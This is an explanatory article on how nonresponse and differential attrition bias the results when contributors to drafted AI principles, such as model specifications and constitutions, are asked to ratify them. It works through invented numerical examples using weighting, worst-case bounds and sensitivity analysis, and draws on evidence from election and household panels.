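# Nonresponse and differential attrition when participants are asked to ratify drafted AI principles

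## Returning drafted AI principles to the people who contributed to them

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should behave. Staff write, or have a language model write, a few pages of principles based on the answers. Some months later, the company sends the principles to the same 1,000 people and asks whether they approve, and 400 answer. This second contact is called a ratification round. The original 1,000 are contributors, the 400 who answer are returners, and the other 600 are non-returners. The return rate is the share of contributors who are returners, here 40%.

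The company now knows what 400 people think of its text, but it cannot assume that the other 600 would have answered the same way, because people who answer a second request may differ from those who don't. Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly over years have written about this problem since the 1960s, as Wagner, Leissou and colleagues (2026) note in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*.

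### Specifications and what drafting adds

A specification is a document of principles or rules meant to govern an AI model's behaviour. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document as a target that it trains models toward and evaluates them against, and that it publishes so outsiders can dispute it. The Model Spec contains hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, defaults that they can, and short examples of compliant and noncompliant responses.

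The exact wording matters because some training methods use the text directly. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model first learns from responses revised against excerpts of the constitution, then from reinforcement learning with feedback based on the constitution instead of human ratings. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and argues that the people who write a constitution cannot establish its legitimacy alone. The paper follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. A developer who accepts even a weak version of that view has a reason to show people the finished text.

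A second reason is how the principles are drafted. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, who submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. Moderation reduced these to 275. The team removed one statement asking the AI to report illegal activity, for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything. The team ranked the remaining statements by "group-aware consensus", a score that multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in each opinion group. With two groups, a statement that 85% of each would accept scores about 0.72. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the developer-written constitution it used for comparison, which set the cutoff at 0.723.

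Next, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turned a requirement into a comparison, so a rude response can be chosen if the alternative is ruder. The researchers listed selection, merging and rewording as threats to the claim that the principles represent what the public wanted.

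Language models can do the same work on far more material. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase people's written values and reasons as candidate principles. They grouped the candidates by meaning, had the model summarise the most central ones in each group and kept the summaries that scored best. One of their examples shows how easily a drafter can misread a preference. A user types a sentence of nonsense words, and an annotator prefers the longer of two replies. Someone who sees only that choice might infer a principle in favour of detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter reply sounded dismissive. The people who supplied the values and reasons have never seen the resulting principles. Bell and colleagues regard these principles only as candidates and want developers to check them with those people before training on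 them.

OpenAI faced the same difficulty when it inferred changes to the Model Spec from about 1,000 people's rankings of chatbot responses. Comments on particular conversations may not support a general rule, and OpenAI wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025) that the ground truth "would require going back to ask humans directly about the proposed ...". It did not take its final proposals back to the participants.

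A developer could ask new people instead. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, recruited a representative sample of the US public for each stage of their process, from the first discussion to the final vote. New respondents can judge whether they like a text, but the developer needs the original contributors to judge whether it keeps the sense of remarks they made months earlier. Even a contributor who recognises her own view in a clause may reject it when she sees it written as a rule for millions of users.

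### The chain of losses

The 600 missing answers are the last in a series of losses. The counts in this table are invented and match the example of 1,000 contributors.

| Step | People left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Target population (a country's adults) | 40,000,000 | |
| Invited to the first round | 20,000 | 0.05% |
| Contributed | 1,000 | 5% |
| Reachable months later | 850 | 85% |
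| Opened the ratification request | 560 | 66% |
| Finished it | 400 | 71% |
| Answered every clause | 320 | 80% |

At the first step, nobody has declined anything. If the 20,000 are picked at random, they should closely resemble the 40 million. But real projects often narrow the pool on purpose. *Collective Constitutional AI* screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. People who failed the screen could not contribute, so they could not appear in any later count of who came back.

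The return rate is the number of finishers divided by the number of contributors, so it leaves out every line above those two in the table. It would be 40% whether the company had needed 2,000 invitations or 200,000 to find its 1,000 contributors. The 400 returners are 2% of the 20,000 people actually invited.

A panel survey's reported response rate can leave out people lost at earlier stages. NORC, a US survey research organisation, gives the example of a panel survey with a reported response rate of 60%. Only 10% of the people approached had agreed to be recruited, 60% of those had completed a first profile questionnaire, and 30% of those were still in the panel. Multiplying the four rates gives about 1%. For a real survey from June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the panel members asked completed the questionnaire. But only 12% had responded to the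 original recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited to join had agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active, so the cumulative rate was 3%. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), whose *Standard Definitions* (2023) set the profession's rules for such figures, requires the cumulative rate for panels of this kind.

Some AI projects could not calculate a response rate for their initial recruitment. Konya and colleagues, for example, recruited participants through Prolific, a commercial pool of people who sign up to take part in studies. AAPOR considers response rates close to meaningless for opt-in samples because nobody can determine the denominator. Such a project can still report exactly what share of its contributors returned.

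The 400 are also 47% of the 850 reachable contributors and 71% of the 560 who opened the request. Both percentages are meaningful, but neither is the return rate.

Researchers also need to define "finished". AAPOR asks them to fix in advance what counts as a complete answer, a partial one and a break-off. In one of its examples, a complete questionnaire has answers to more than 80% of the questions and a partial one has answers to between 50% and 80%. Suppose the draft has twenty clauses, and 40 further contributors answered twelve of them and stopped. A company that accepts partial answers then has 440 returners instead of 400. Skipped clauses also leave each clause with its own set of respondents, and a clause that people found hard to understand may have fewer than the rest.

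Answers about single clauses also don't show how people judge the whole document. When Bell and colleagues showed 51 people two competing constitutions, 41 preferred the same one for personal use. A separate group of 50 rated principles from both documents one at a time, and their ratings showed no significant difference in personal preference. The samples are small, but the results are reason enough to ask participants in a ratification round about the complete text as well as its parts.

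### Nonresponse, attrition and differential attrition

Nonresponse is the failure to get an answer from someone who was asked, at any stage from the first invitation onward. Wagner and colleagues use the word only for failures at recruitment, whereas AAPOR also applies it to panel members who do not answer a particular survey. The wider sense suits a process with several requests. Attrition is the loss, in a later round, of people who took part in an earlier one.

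Three residents of the invented country show how nonresponse differs from attrition. Anna never received an invitation, so her absence is neither. Ben received one in the spring and ignored it, which is nonresponse but not attrition, because he never contributed. Carla contributed in the spring but did not answer the company's request in the autumn, so her absence is both. People who miss one round of a long-running study sometimes return for the next, so a developer that revises its specification every year could hear from Carla again.

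Attrition is differential when some groups drop out at a higher rate than others. Suppose the 1,000 contributors are split evenly into a younger and an older half. If each half loses 300 people, attrition does not differ by age. If one half loses 375 and the other 225, it does. The overall return rate is 40% in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the difference. A company can check for differential attrition on anything it recorded in the first round, which may include people's views on AI as well as their age or education. It has no first-round record of their opinions of the draft, because the draft did not exist yet.

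Random attrition does little harm beyond some loss of precision, but attrition related to a characteristic of the participants can distort the result. The size of the distortion depends on how closely that characteristic is related to their opinions. For this reason, AAPOR warns that a response rate alone is not enough to determine whether nonresponse has caused error, or how much.

### Why contributors do not reply

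Wagner and colleagues sort attrition by stage: researchers fail to locate a person, fail to make contact, or make contact but fail to win cooperation. Interpreting a contributor's silence about a draft depends more on the reason for it than on the stage. The contributor may not have received the request, may have been unable or too busy to answer, or may have been unwilling.

Contributors may not be reached because they have changed their email address, or because a spam filter or full inbox kept them from seeing the email. They have not read the draft, so its content cannot have caused their silence. Much the same is true of contributors who have died or fallen ill, who cannot read the language of the draft, or who put the task off until the deadline had passed.

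Refusing to take part can express an opinion of the draft, but often it does not, so refusals cannot simply be counted as votes against it. Some people are tired of questionnaires or think the payment is too small. Others distrust the company, and may have done so before the draft existed. Contributors who read the principles may decline because they dislike them, or because they agree with them and see no point in saying so.

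Contributors' silence can change the result even when it expresses no opinion of the draft. If many of those who were too busy to respond are nurses on night shifts, and nurses take an unusual view of the clause on medical advice, their absence shifts the figure for that clause even though the draft did not drive them away. This can happen with any of the three reasons for silence, as long as the same factor affects both whether people respond and what they think.

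A developer will rarely know which reason applied. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 413 of the 4,069 people asked never logged on or never came to the phone, 118 made contact but answered nothing, and 48 began and broke off. Pew counted the 413 as non-contacts and the other two groups as refusals. The 413 could include both people who never saw the invitation and people who saw it and deleted it, and the survey log does not show which were which. Refusals can also include people who never refused, because under AAPOR's guidance a person who makes an appointment for an interview and misses it normally counts as a refusal.

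The invented ratification round would leave a similar record. Of its 600 non-returners, 150 were unreachable, 290 did not open the request and 160 opened it without finishing. Only the 160 certainly saw the request, and where each one stopped is probably the company's best evidence of a connection between the text and not responding. Some of the 290 may have deleted the message because they recognised the company's name in the subject line.

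This affects how a developer may label its principles. Beltoft and colleagues propose marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A provision is settled when deliberation converges and nobody raises a material objection. The absence of objections is informative among people who have discussed a text together, but much less so after an emailed ratification round, because 440 of the 600 silent contributors may never have seen the clause.

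A developer that receives answers from 400 of 1,000 contributors therefore needs to find out which contributors answer a later request and whether their opinions differ from those of the contributors who do not. It also needs to find out what it may then claim, and whether it may do so on behalf of only those who answered, all the contributors, or the public they came from.

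## How missing replies change an endorsement figure

In the first round, the company with 1,000 contributors and 400 returners also asked contributors how interested they were in politics. Half were very interested and half were not. Months later, 300 of the 500 high-interest contributors returned, and 270 of them endorsed the draft. Only 100 of the 500 low-interest contributors returned, and 50 of them endorsed it. In total, 320 of the 400 returners, or 80%, endorsed the draft.

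Hypothetical answers for the other 600, which no real company could know, can show how far this figure can differ from the opinion of all 1,000. In this example, 80% of the high-interest non-returners and 40% of the low-interest ones would have endorsed the draft.

| | Contributors | Returned | Endorsed, among returners | Would have endorsed, among non-returners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High interest | 500 | 300 (60%) | 270 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
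| Low interest | 500 | 100 (20%) | 50 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 320 (80%) | 320 of 600 (53%) |

Of the 1,000 contributors, 640 (64%) favour the draft, so the figure from the returners is 16 points too high.

### Two formulas for the bias

The 16 points are the nonresponse bias, meaning the endorsement share among returners minus the share among all contributors. Write r for the return rate, R for endorsement among returners and N for endorsement among non-returners. The share among all contributors is an average of the two groups, each counted according to its size:

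endorsement among contributors = r × R + (1 − r) × N

Subtracting this from R gives the bias:

bias = (1 − r) × (R − N)

In the example, the bias is 60% of the difference between 80% and 53.3%, or 16 points. Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, a guideline for survey researchers, stress that the bias is the product of the nonresponse rate and the difference between returners and non-returners, so it disappears if either is zero. If both groups feel the same about the draft, even a 5% return rate causes no bias, but a 90% return rate can still cause a bias of eight points if 80% of returners endorse the draft and no non-returners do. The company knows its return rate and the endorsement rate among returners, but it can't calculate the bias without the endorsement rate among non-returners.

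This formula treats returners and non-returners as two fixed types of people, but somebody who ignores an email on Monday might have answered it on Thursday. Survey researchers therefore also use a model in which each person has a response propensity, the probability of answering a given round. According to Koch and Blohm, this propensity depends on factors such as the topic, the length of the questionnaire and the payment, so the same people would have different propensities if the request were different.

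Let p be a contributor's propensity, and let y be 1 if the contributor would endorse the draft and 0 if not. The expected number of returners is the sum of p over all contributors, and the expected number of returners who endorse is the sum of p × y. In a large group, the endorsement share among returners will be close to the second sum divided by the first, which is the mean of p × y divided by the mean of p. Subtracting the true share, the mean of y, leaves:

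bias ≈ [mean of (p × y) − mean of p × mean of y] ÷ mean of p

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of propensity and endorsement. It is positive when people who would endorse the draft are more likely to return than people who would not. In the example, the mean propensity is 0.40 and the mean of y is 0.64. The mean of p × y is 0.32, because 320 of the 1,000 contributors favoured the draft and returned. The covariance is 0.32 − 0.256 = 0.064, and dividing it by the mean propensity gives 0.16, the same 16 points.

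The second formula is useful because it directs attention to why response propensity and opinion are correlated. Koch and Blohm describe two ways this can happen. A third factor may influence both, as when interest in politics affects how people vote and whether they answer an election survey. Or the thing being measured may itself affect whether people respond, as when people who read poorly fail to return a written questionnaire about literacy. Both could occur in a ratification round. The company recorded people's interest and can try to adjust for it, but it has no record of who closed the page because a clause annoyed them.

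The formulas also show why reminders may not help. Suppose the company's reminders bring in another 150 people, raising the return rate from 40% to 55%. If all 150 are high-interest contributors who endorse at 80%, like the rest of the high-interest non-returners, the company gains 120 endorsements, for a total of 440 from 550 returners. The share is still 80% and the bias is still 16 points. If the 150 are instead low-interest contributors who endorse at 40%, the return rate is still 55%, but the share falls to 69% and the bias to five points.

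### How well response rates predict bias

The survey methodologist Robert Groves published a meta-analysis of nonresponse bias in 2006. Koch and Blohm report that it found much of the variation in bias between questions within the same survey, not between surveys with different response rates. A compilation of 59 studies that Groves published with Emilia Peytcheva in 2008 found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013). These findings contradict what many researchers had long assumed, that the difference between people who answer and people who do not is roughly constant, so a higher response rate always means less bias.

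Nonresponse bias therefore varies by clause within a ratification round. If nearly everybody accepts a clause, such as one asking the AI to be polite, its endorsement figure will be about the same whichever participants return. In the same round, the figure for a clause on how the AI should discuss elections could be off by 20 points.

Researchers have also run the same questionnaire with different amounts of effort to get replies. In one US comparison described by the National Research Council, a five-day telephone survey had a response rate of 25%, and a longer, more rigorous one had 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight points in the other seven. This is only partly reassuring, because the better survey also missed half of the people, and both surveys may have missed the same kinds of people. Comparisons with a nearly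 complete count can be less reassuring. A Belgian health survey with a response rate of 61% gave an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that from the census, which 96.5% of people had answered.

*Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) examined 776 European surveys carried out between 1999 and 2020. It measured bias using the share of women among married respondents living in two-person households, which should be very close to half in every country. In each of the four survey programmes, between 20% and 25% of surveys missed that share by more than chance would normally allow, when only about 5% should have. Response rates fell by seven or eight percentage points per decade, but the bias did not grow and was unrelated to the response rate.

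How far this applies to a ratification round is doubtful. The four programmes had typical response rates of about 47% to 60% and careful fieldwork, and the measure covers only sex. A contributor's opinion of a draft probably has more to do with whether they answer questions about it than a person's sex has to do with whether they answer a survey. The literature is also mixed. Jabkowski and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, by Carina Cornesse and Michael Bosnjak, which found that surveys with higher response rates tended to have less bias.

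The return rate limits how large the bias can be. Jabkowski and colleagues calculate that when a response rate falls from 56% to 43%, the expected bias on an evenly split question rises from about four percentage points to almost six, even if responding is only weakly correlated with the answer. US government agencies that sponsor surveys must analyse possible nonresponse bias whenever they expect fewer than 80% of people to respond. A company with a 40% return rate would be well below that threshold.

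### Missing completely at random, at random and not at random

Whether a company can correct its figure depends on what the missing answers are related to. Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, and *Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random* (2025) gives the standard definitions.

Answers are missing completely at random if the chance that an answer is missing is unrelated to any characteristic of the person, recorded or not. This would be true if a faulty mail server had delivered the company's request to 400 contributors picked at random. About 200 of them would have come from each half, and their endorsement share would have been close to 64%.

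Answers are "missing at random" if the chance that an answer is missing depends only on things the researchers have recorded. Despite the name, the pattern may be far from random. In the example, high-interest contributors return three times as often as low-interest ones. Their answers are still missing at random if, among people with the same recorded interest, those who return have the same mix of opinions as those who don't.

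Answers are "missing not at random" if the chance that an answer is missing depends on something unrecorded, which can be the answer itself. In the example, 90% of high-interest returners endorse the draft, but only 80% of high-interest non-returners would. In the low-interest half, the figures are 50% and 40%. Interest therefore does not fully explain the difference in endorsement between returners and non-returners.

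The company sees the same 400 answers whichever of these is true. This table gives the endorsement share among all contributors under different assumptions about the 600 non-returners:

| Assumption about the non-returners | Their endorsement | Endorsement among all contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Same as returners overall | 80% | 80% |
| Same as returners with equal interest | 63% | 70% |
| Ten points below returners with equal interest | 53% | 64% |
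| None would endorse | 0% | 32% |
| All would endorse | 100% | 92% |

The company can rule out that its answers are missing completely at random, because 60% of one half returned and only 20% of the other, a difference much too large for chance. But it can't use the 400 answers to choose between 70% and 64%, because that requires knowing what non-returners think, and none of them have answered.

Many researchers nevertheless assume that data are missing at random, since this lets them calculate a single corrected number. The economist Charles Manski has criticised this practice for decades. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he argues that the assumption is rarely credible when researchers merely observe who answers. In his view, it is widely accepted in perhaps one situation, an ideal randomised experiment, where random assignment determines which treatment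 each person gets and therefore which outcome stays unobserved. Ratification differs from such an experiment because contributors are not randomly assigned to reply or not.

### Weighting

If answers are missing at random, weighting removes the bias. The usual method, inverse-probability weighting, counts each returner as one divided by the probability that a person of that kind returns. High-interest contributors return with a probability of 0.6, so each high-interest returner counts as 1.67 people. Low-interest contributors return with a probability of 0.2, so each low-interest returner counts as five. These weights restore the original half-and-half mix. The 270 high-interest endorsements then count as 450 and the 50 low-interest ones as 250, which gives 700 endorsements out of 1,000, or 70%.

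The company can calculate the probabilities of returning by counting if it uses only one characteristic, but with several it needs a statistical model that predicts who returns, fitted to all the contributors, including those whose opinion of the draft is missing. *Incorporating Missingness in a Framework for Generating Realistic Synthetic Randomized Controlled Trial* (2025) describes this procedure and compares people who drop out of a medical trial to people who do not respond to a survey. The method works only if every kind of person has some chance of returning. If no low-interest contributors had returned, there would have been no replies from them to weight. The 150 contributors whom the company could not reach also had no chance of returning, and weighting represents them only if they think like reachable people with the same recorded characteristics.

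In this example, weighting lowers the endorsement figure from 80% to 70%, but the true figure is 64%. The remaining six-point gap comes from differences between those who replied and those who didn't within each half. Among high-interest contributors, 40% are missing, and they endorse at a rate ten points lower than those who replied, which inflates that half's figure by four points. Among low-interest contributors, 80% are missing, and the same ten-point difference inflates the figure by eight points. Averaging the two halves gives the six-point gap.

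The National Research Council gives examples of nonresponse that weighting can correct and nonresponse that it cannot. In a 2005 US survey on adult education, women responded more often than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem. In surveys of volunteering, people who volunteer are also more likely to respond, so as response rates fell, volunteers probably made up a growing share of respondents. Weighting by characteristics such as age and education cannot remove this difference, because it exists within each group. A ratification round is more like the volunteering surveys, since commenting on a company's document for little or no pay is a little like volunteering.

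According to *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012), weights offer some protection when the characteristics behind them strongly predict who responds, what they answer, or both. The paper names interest in the survey's topic as one such characteristic, and in election and household panels, interest has predicted who returns. Age and sex are easier to obtain but often give less protection. Koch and Blohm cite a 2009 meta-analysis in which bias in demographic characteristics did not predict bias in the survey's actual questions. So if a company shows that its returners have the same age and sex distribution as its contributors, it has shown very little about their opinions.

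Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few people count for a lot. The effective number of respondents is commonly approximated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the company this comes to 300, so its 400 weighted answers are about as informative as 300 unweighted ones. A pollster would report a margin of error of about 4.9 points for 400 random respondents and about 5.7 for 300. If only ten low-interest contributors had returned, each would have counted as 50 people, and the 310 weighted answers would have been about as informative as 39 unweighted ones. Dominitz and Manski (2024) calculate in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that design and weighting increased the margin of error of a New York Times/Siena College election poll in the summer of 2024 from 2.5 points to 2.8. They add that many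 polling organisations leave such increases out.

### Using the first round's answers

Survey researchers usually know very little about the people who did not answer. They may have an address, perhaps an age, and sometimes an interviewer's note about the house. Koch and Blohm point out that researchers rarely know anything about non-respondents' views on the survey's subject, since otherwise they would not have needed the survey. A company running a ratification round has more information, because every non-returner took part in the first round and gave opinions on how AI should behave. The National Research Council notes that researchers running panel surveys can likewise use a completed first wave to compare later non-respondents with respondents and adjust for the differences.

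Suppose the company also recorded in the first round whether each contributor agreed with a statement that later became the draft's central principle. It can then sort contributors into four groups.

| Interest and first-round opinion | Contributors | Returned | Endorsed, among returners |
|---|---|---|---|
| High interest, agreed | 320 | 240 | 228 (95%) |
| High interest, did not agree | 180 | 60 | 42 (70%) |
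| Low interest, agreed | 120 | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Low interest, did not agree | 380 | 60 | 18 (30%) |

The 400 returners and 320 endorsements are the same as before. But the company can now see, without looking at any answers about the draft, that 280 of its returners (70%) had agreed with the statement, compared with 440 of all the contributors (44%). If it weights each group back to its original size, it gets the true endorsement share of 64%. The additional weighting reduces the effective number of respondents only from 300 to about 268.

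The correction removes all the bias here because the invented non-returners endorse at the same rate as the returners in their group. The answers are missing at random given both interest and earlier opinion, but not given interest alone. Whether a company's missing answers are missing at random therefore depends partly on what it asked in the first round. A real company can expect adjustments based on its records to remove only some of the bias, because contributors can change their minds between rounds and some will object to wording or new clauses that no first-round question covered.

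A company can also use the records to look for signs of bias that weighting would miss. *A Case Study of Nonresponse Bias Analysis In Educational Assessment Surveys* (2021) uses two such checks. The first sorts respondents by their predicted probability of responding and compares their answers. In the example, returners from the half with a 60% chance of returning endorse at 90%, and returners from the half with a 20% chance endorse at 50%, so endorsement is lower among those who were less likely to return. The second predicts everybody's answer from what is already known and compares the average prediction for respondents with the average for the full sample. The researchers then vary their assumption about how far nonresponse depends on the answer itself and see how much the estimate changes. This second check works well only when the predictions are good, which is another reason to ask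 first-round questions closely related to what the draft is likely to contain.

### Bounds without assumptions

A company can work out the lowest and highest possible endorsement without assuming anything about its non-returners. If none of the 600 would endorse the draft, the 320 known endorsements make 32% of all contributors. If all of them would, the total is 920, or 92%. Manski introduced formal analysis of such worst-case bounds in 1989. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people who did not answer, here 60 points. Recruiting more contributors would not narrow it if the same share returned. With 100,000 contributors and 40,000 returners, the bounds would still be 60 points apart.

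Weighting does not narrow the bounds either. Endorsement could be anywhere from 54% to 94% in the high-interest half and from 10% to 90% in the low-interest half, which again averages to overall bounds of 32% and 92%. Dominitz and Manski conclude that weights are useless to a pollster who knows nothing about the preferences of those who did not respond. Weighting moved the figure from 80% to 70% only because it assumed that people with equal interest have equal opinions.

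Dominitz and Manski's main example is the New York Times/Siena College poll. Callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among decided voters, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski replace this with a total margin of error that also covers nonresponse. Assuming nothing about the people who did not take part, they get 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points, so the poll on its own rules out almost no level of support for Trump.

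Many statisticians have concluded from such results that the bounds are not worth calculating. Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the values were too large to be useful. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a report on nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, a US survey of social attitudes, makes the same objection. If half of respondents give a particular answer and a quarter of the sample is missing, the true share lies between 37.5% and 62.5%, and the report calls such estimates "so large as to be meaningless".

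Manski replies that wide bounds honestly describe what the data can establish. His "law of decreasing credibility" states that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. A company that wants a narrower range than 32% to 92% can add assumptions, but it should list them. Bounds are not always wide. *Bounding MrP* (2026) calculates them for estimates of regional opinion on Swiss referendums and on same-sex marriage in the United States, where researchers knew the distribution of each population characteristic but not how the characteristics combined. The bounds were narrow in both cases, but there the known distributions limited much of what the missing information could be. The company has no comparable information about the views of the 600 contributors who did not reply.

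Even a wide range can answer some questions, such as whether most contributors support the draft. If 90% of contributors had returned and 80% of those had endorsed the draft, support among all contributors would be between 72% and 82%, and the company could claim a majority without assuming anything about those who didn't return. With a return rate of 40% it cannot, because even if all 400 who returned endorsed the draft, they would make up only 40% of contributors.

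### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under a series of assumptions between assuming nothing about the missing answers and assuming they are missing at random, and reports how the result changes. Dominitz and Manski do this for the election poll. If between 30% and 70% of the people who did not respond preferred Trump, the total margin of error drops from 49.3 points to 19.7. If those people were at most ten points less favourable to Trump than respondents, and not more favourable, the estimate becomes 49.5% plus or minus 5.1 points. That is far more useful than the worst-case result, but it no longer shows Trump ahead.

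The company can do the same with its weighted figure of 70%. If non-returners endorse the draft at a rate d points lower than returners with the same interest, the endorsement share among all contributors is 70 − 0.6 × d. A gap of 10 points gives 64%, and 20 gives 58%. Support falls to half at about 33 points, when 57% of high-interest and 17% of low-interest non-returners would endorse. Readers can accept that most contributors support the draft unless they find a gap that large plausible, so those who disagree know that their dispute is about the size of the gap.

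To report a single number, the company has to choose a point in the range. Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint because it minimises the largest possible error. For the company's worst-case bounds, the midpoint is 62%. *Bounding MrP* warns that the midpoint is not a natural default, since nothing in the data favours it over other values in the range. The midpoint is close to the true 64% here only by coincidence.

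Some researchers try to estimate the dependence between opinion and response instead of assuming a range for it. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) does this for the American National Election Studies, a long-running US election survey, which had a nonresponse rate of 65%. The model uses respondents' ratings of the interview as a proxy for their willingness to respond, assuming that people who disliked the interview resemble those who never gave one. On one question, the estimated correlation between willingness and opinion was about 0.14, and the adjusted shares moved modestly toward the answer that things had "gotten worse". A company could ask its returners a similar question about the ratification round. The result would depend heavily on whether reluctant returners resemble non-returners, which Koch and Blohm warn is not certain.

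### When endorsers return more readily

It is also possible to start from how readily people return. Let S be the true endorsement share among contributors, and let k be the return ratio, meaning the return rate of contributors who would endorse the draft divided by the return rate of those who would not. Counting the returners of each kind gives:

apparent support = (k × S) ÷ (k × S + 1 − S)

Suppose only 450 of the 1,000 contributors favour the draft, and 44% of them return, compared with 24% of the 550 others. The return ratio is 44 ÷ 24, or about 1.83. The company receives 198 endorsements and 132 refusals, so 60% of those who return support a text that most contributors do not. The company sees only the overall return rate of 33%, which would not look unusual. Return rates of 4.4% and 2.4% would also give 60%, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two rates. A very high overall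 return rate does limit that ratio, though. If 950 of the 1,000 had returned, apparent support could not have exceeded about 47%, even with every supporter among them.

The formula is simpler when written with odds, which are supporters divided by opponents. The apparent odds equal the true odds multiplied by the return ratio k, so a company can estimate the true odds by dividing the apparent odds by any value of k it considers possible. In the main example, 320 returners endorsed and 80 did not, so the apparent odds are 4 to 1.

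| Return ratio (endorsers ÷ others) | True endorsement if returners show 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.25 | 64% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 50% |

In the example, 320 of the 640 supporters returned (50%) but only 80 of the 360 others (22%), a ratio of 2.25. For the majority to disappear, the ratio would have to be four, with 64% of supporters returning and 16% of the rest. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) applies a more general version of this reasoning to a study of poverty in Australia, limiting how strongly a person's chance of dropping out between waves may depend on income.

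A company can't calculate its own return ratio because it doesn't know how many non-returners support the draft. It can judge which ratios are plausible only from studies in which researchers knew something about participants' opinions before some dropped out.

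## Election and household panels: who answers later waves

Election and household panels are a good source of studies on who answers later waves. Researchers interview a large group of people about their age, education, interests and opinions, and go back to them weeks or years later. They can then compare those who stayed with those who left on anything they asked about at the start.

### How many people return

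In *Reducing attrition in phone-based panel surveys*, Alrababah, Casalis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 128 panels that political scientists had set up for their own research and published in 13 leading journals between 2005 and 2021. The median panel lasted two months, and about 80% had only one follow-up, much like a ratification round. Among the online panels the paper lists, return rates at the first follow-up ranged from 37% to 98%, with a median of about 77%.

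The length of the wait explains only part of this range. One US panel of 1,799 people kept 37% after seven to ten days, while another, of 182 people, kept 98% after six weeks. The effect of time is easier to see in panels that had more than one follow-up. The percentages in this table are shares of the first wave.

| Online panel | First wave | First follow-up | Later follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
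| United Kingdom | 2,703 | 82% after 3 months | 60% after 12 months |
| Germany | 3,435 | 76% after 4 months | 58% after 9 months, 44% after 15 |
| United States | 2,635 | 72% after 9 months | 58% after 16 months, 54% after 24 |
| Denmark | 2,902 | 68% after 1 month | 62% after 4 months, 54% after 16 |

Some later figures are low partly because the researchers invited only people who had answered the previous wave. One US panel did this for most of its waves, and 57% of its 2012 respondents answered after 26 months. When it invited all of them again at 39 months, 60% answered.

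If a company's contributors were like these panel members, it might therefore expect 60% to 80% of them to return after a few months. The 40% in the invented example would be a poor result. But many of the online panels drew on commercial pools whose members regularly answer surveys for payment, and contributors to a public consultation may not have that habit.

It may not have good contact details either. In a Swiss panel of 2,401 people, only 1,973 gave an email address, and 1,789 of those answered the follow-up. That is 91% of those who gave an address but 75% of the first wave. Alrababah and colleagues had a similar problem with their panel of 3,003 Syrian refugees in Lebanon. About 77% took part in the first follow-up, but 14% of the original sample never took part again and had phone numbers that were invalid or belonged to somebody else.

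### Interest in politics

The American National Election Studies normally interviews people in the weeks before a presidential election and again in the weeks after. In *The Politics of Survey Participation*, Thornton and Dejesus Lina (2026) compared people who completed the second interview with those who did not. Their main analysis covers 22,112 respondents in ten elections from 1980 to 2016.

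| Recorded before the election | Completed the second interview | Did not complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the campaign (1 to 3) | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Intended to abstain | 23% | 30% |
| Intended to vote for the eventual winner | 41% | 34% |
| Strength of party attachment (1 to 4) | 2.87 | 2.79 |
| Gap between ratings of the two parties (0 to 100) | 33.8 | 32.9 |
| Extremity of positions on issues (0 to 3) | 1.43 | 1.52 |

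People who completed the second interview were more interested and less likely to have planned to abstain, but the gaps are small. If nine in ten people had completed it, the shares in the table would mean that 87% of intended abstainers came back, compared with 91% of everybody else.

Thornton and Dejesus Lina also estimated the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. A one-step increase in interest raised the odds of completing the second interview (the number who complete it divided by the number who don't) by about 18%. The odds were about 40% higher for the most interested people than for the least interested. If the least interested contributors to a specification had a 40% chance of returning, the same difference in odds would give the most interested a 48% chance.

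In the invented company's ratification round, 20% of low-interest contributors and 60% of high-interest ones returned, a much larger gap than interest produces in these election surveys. If the rates had been 40% and 48%, and returners and non-returners had differed in no other way, 66% of returners would have endorsed the draft, only two points above the true figure of 64%.

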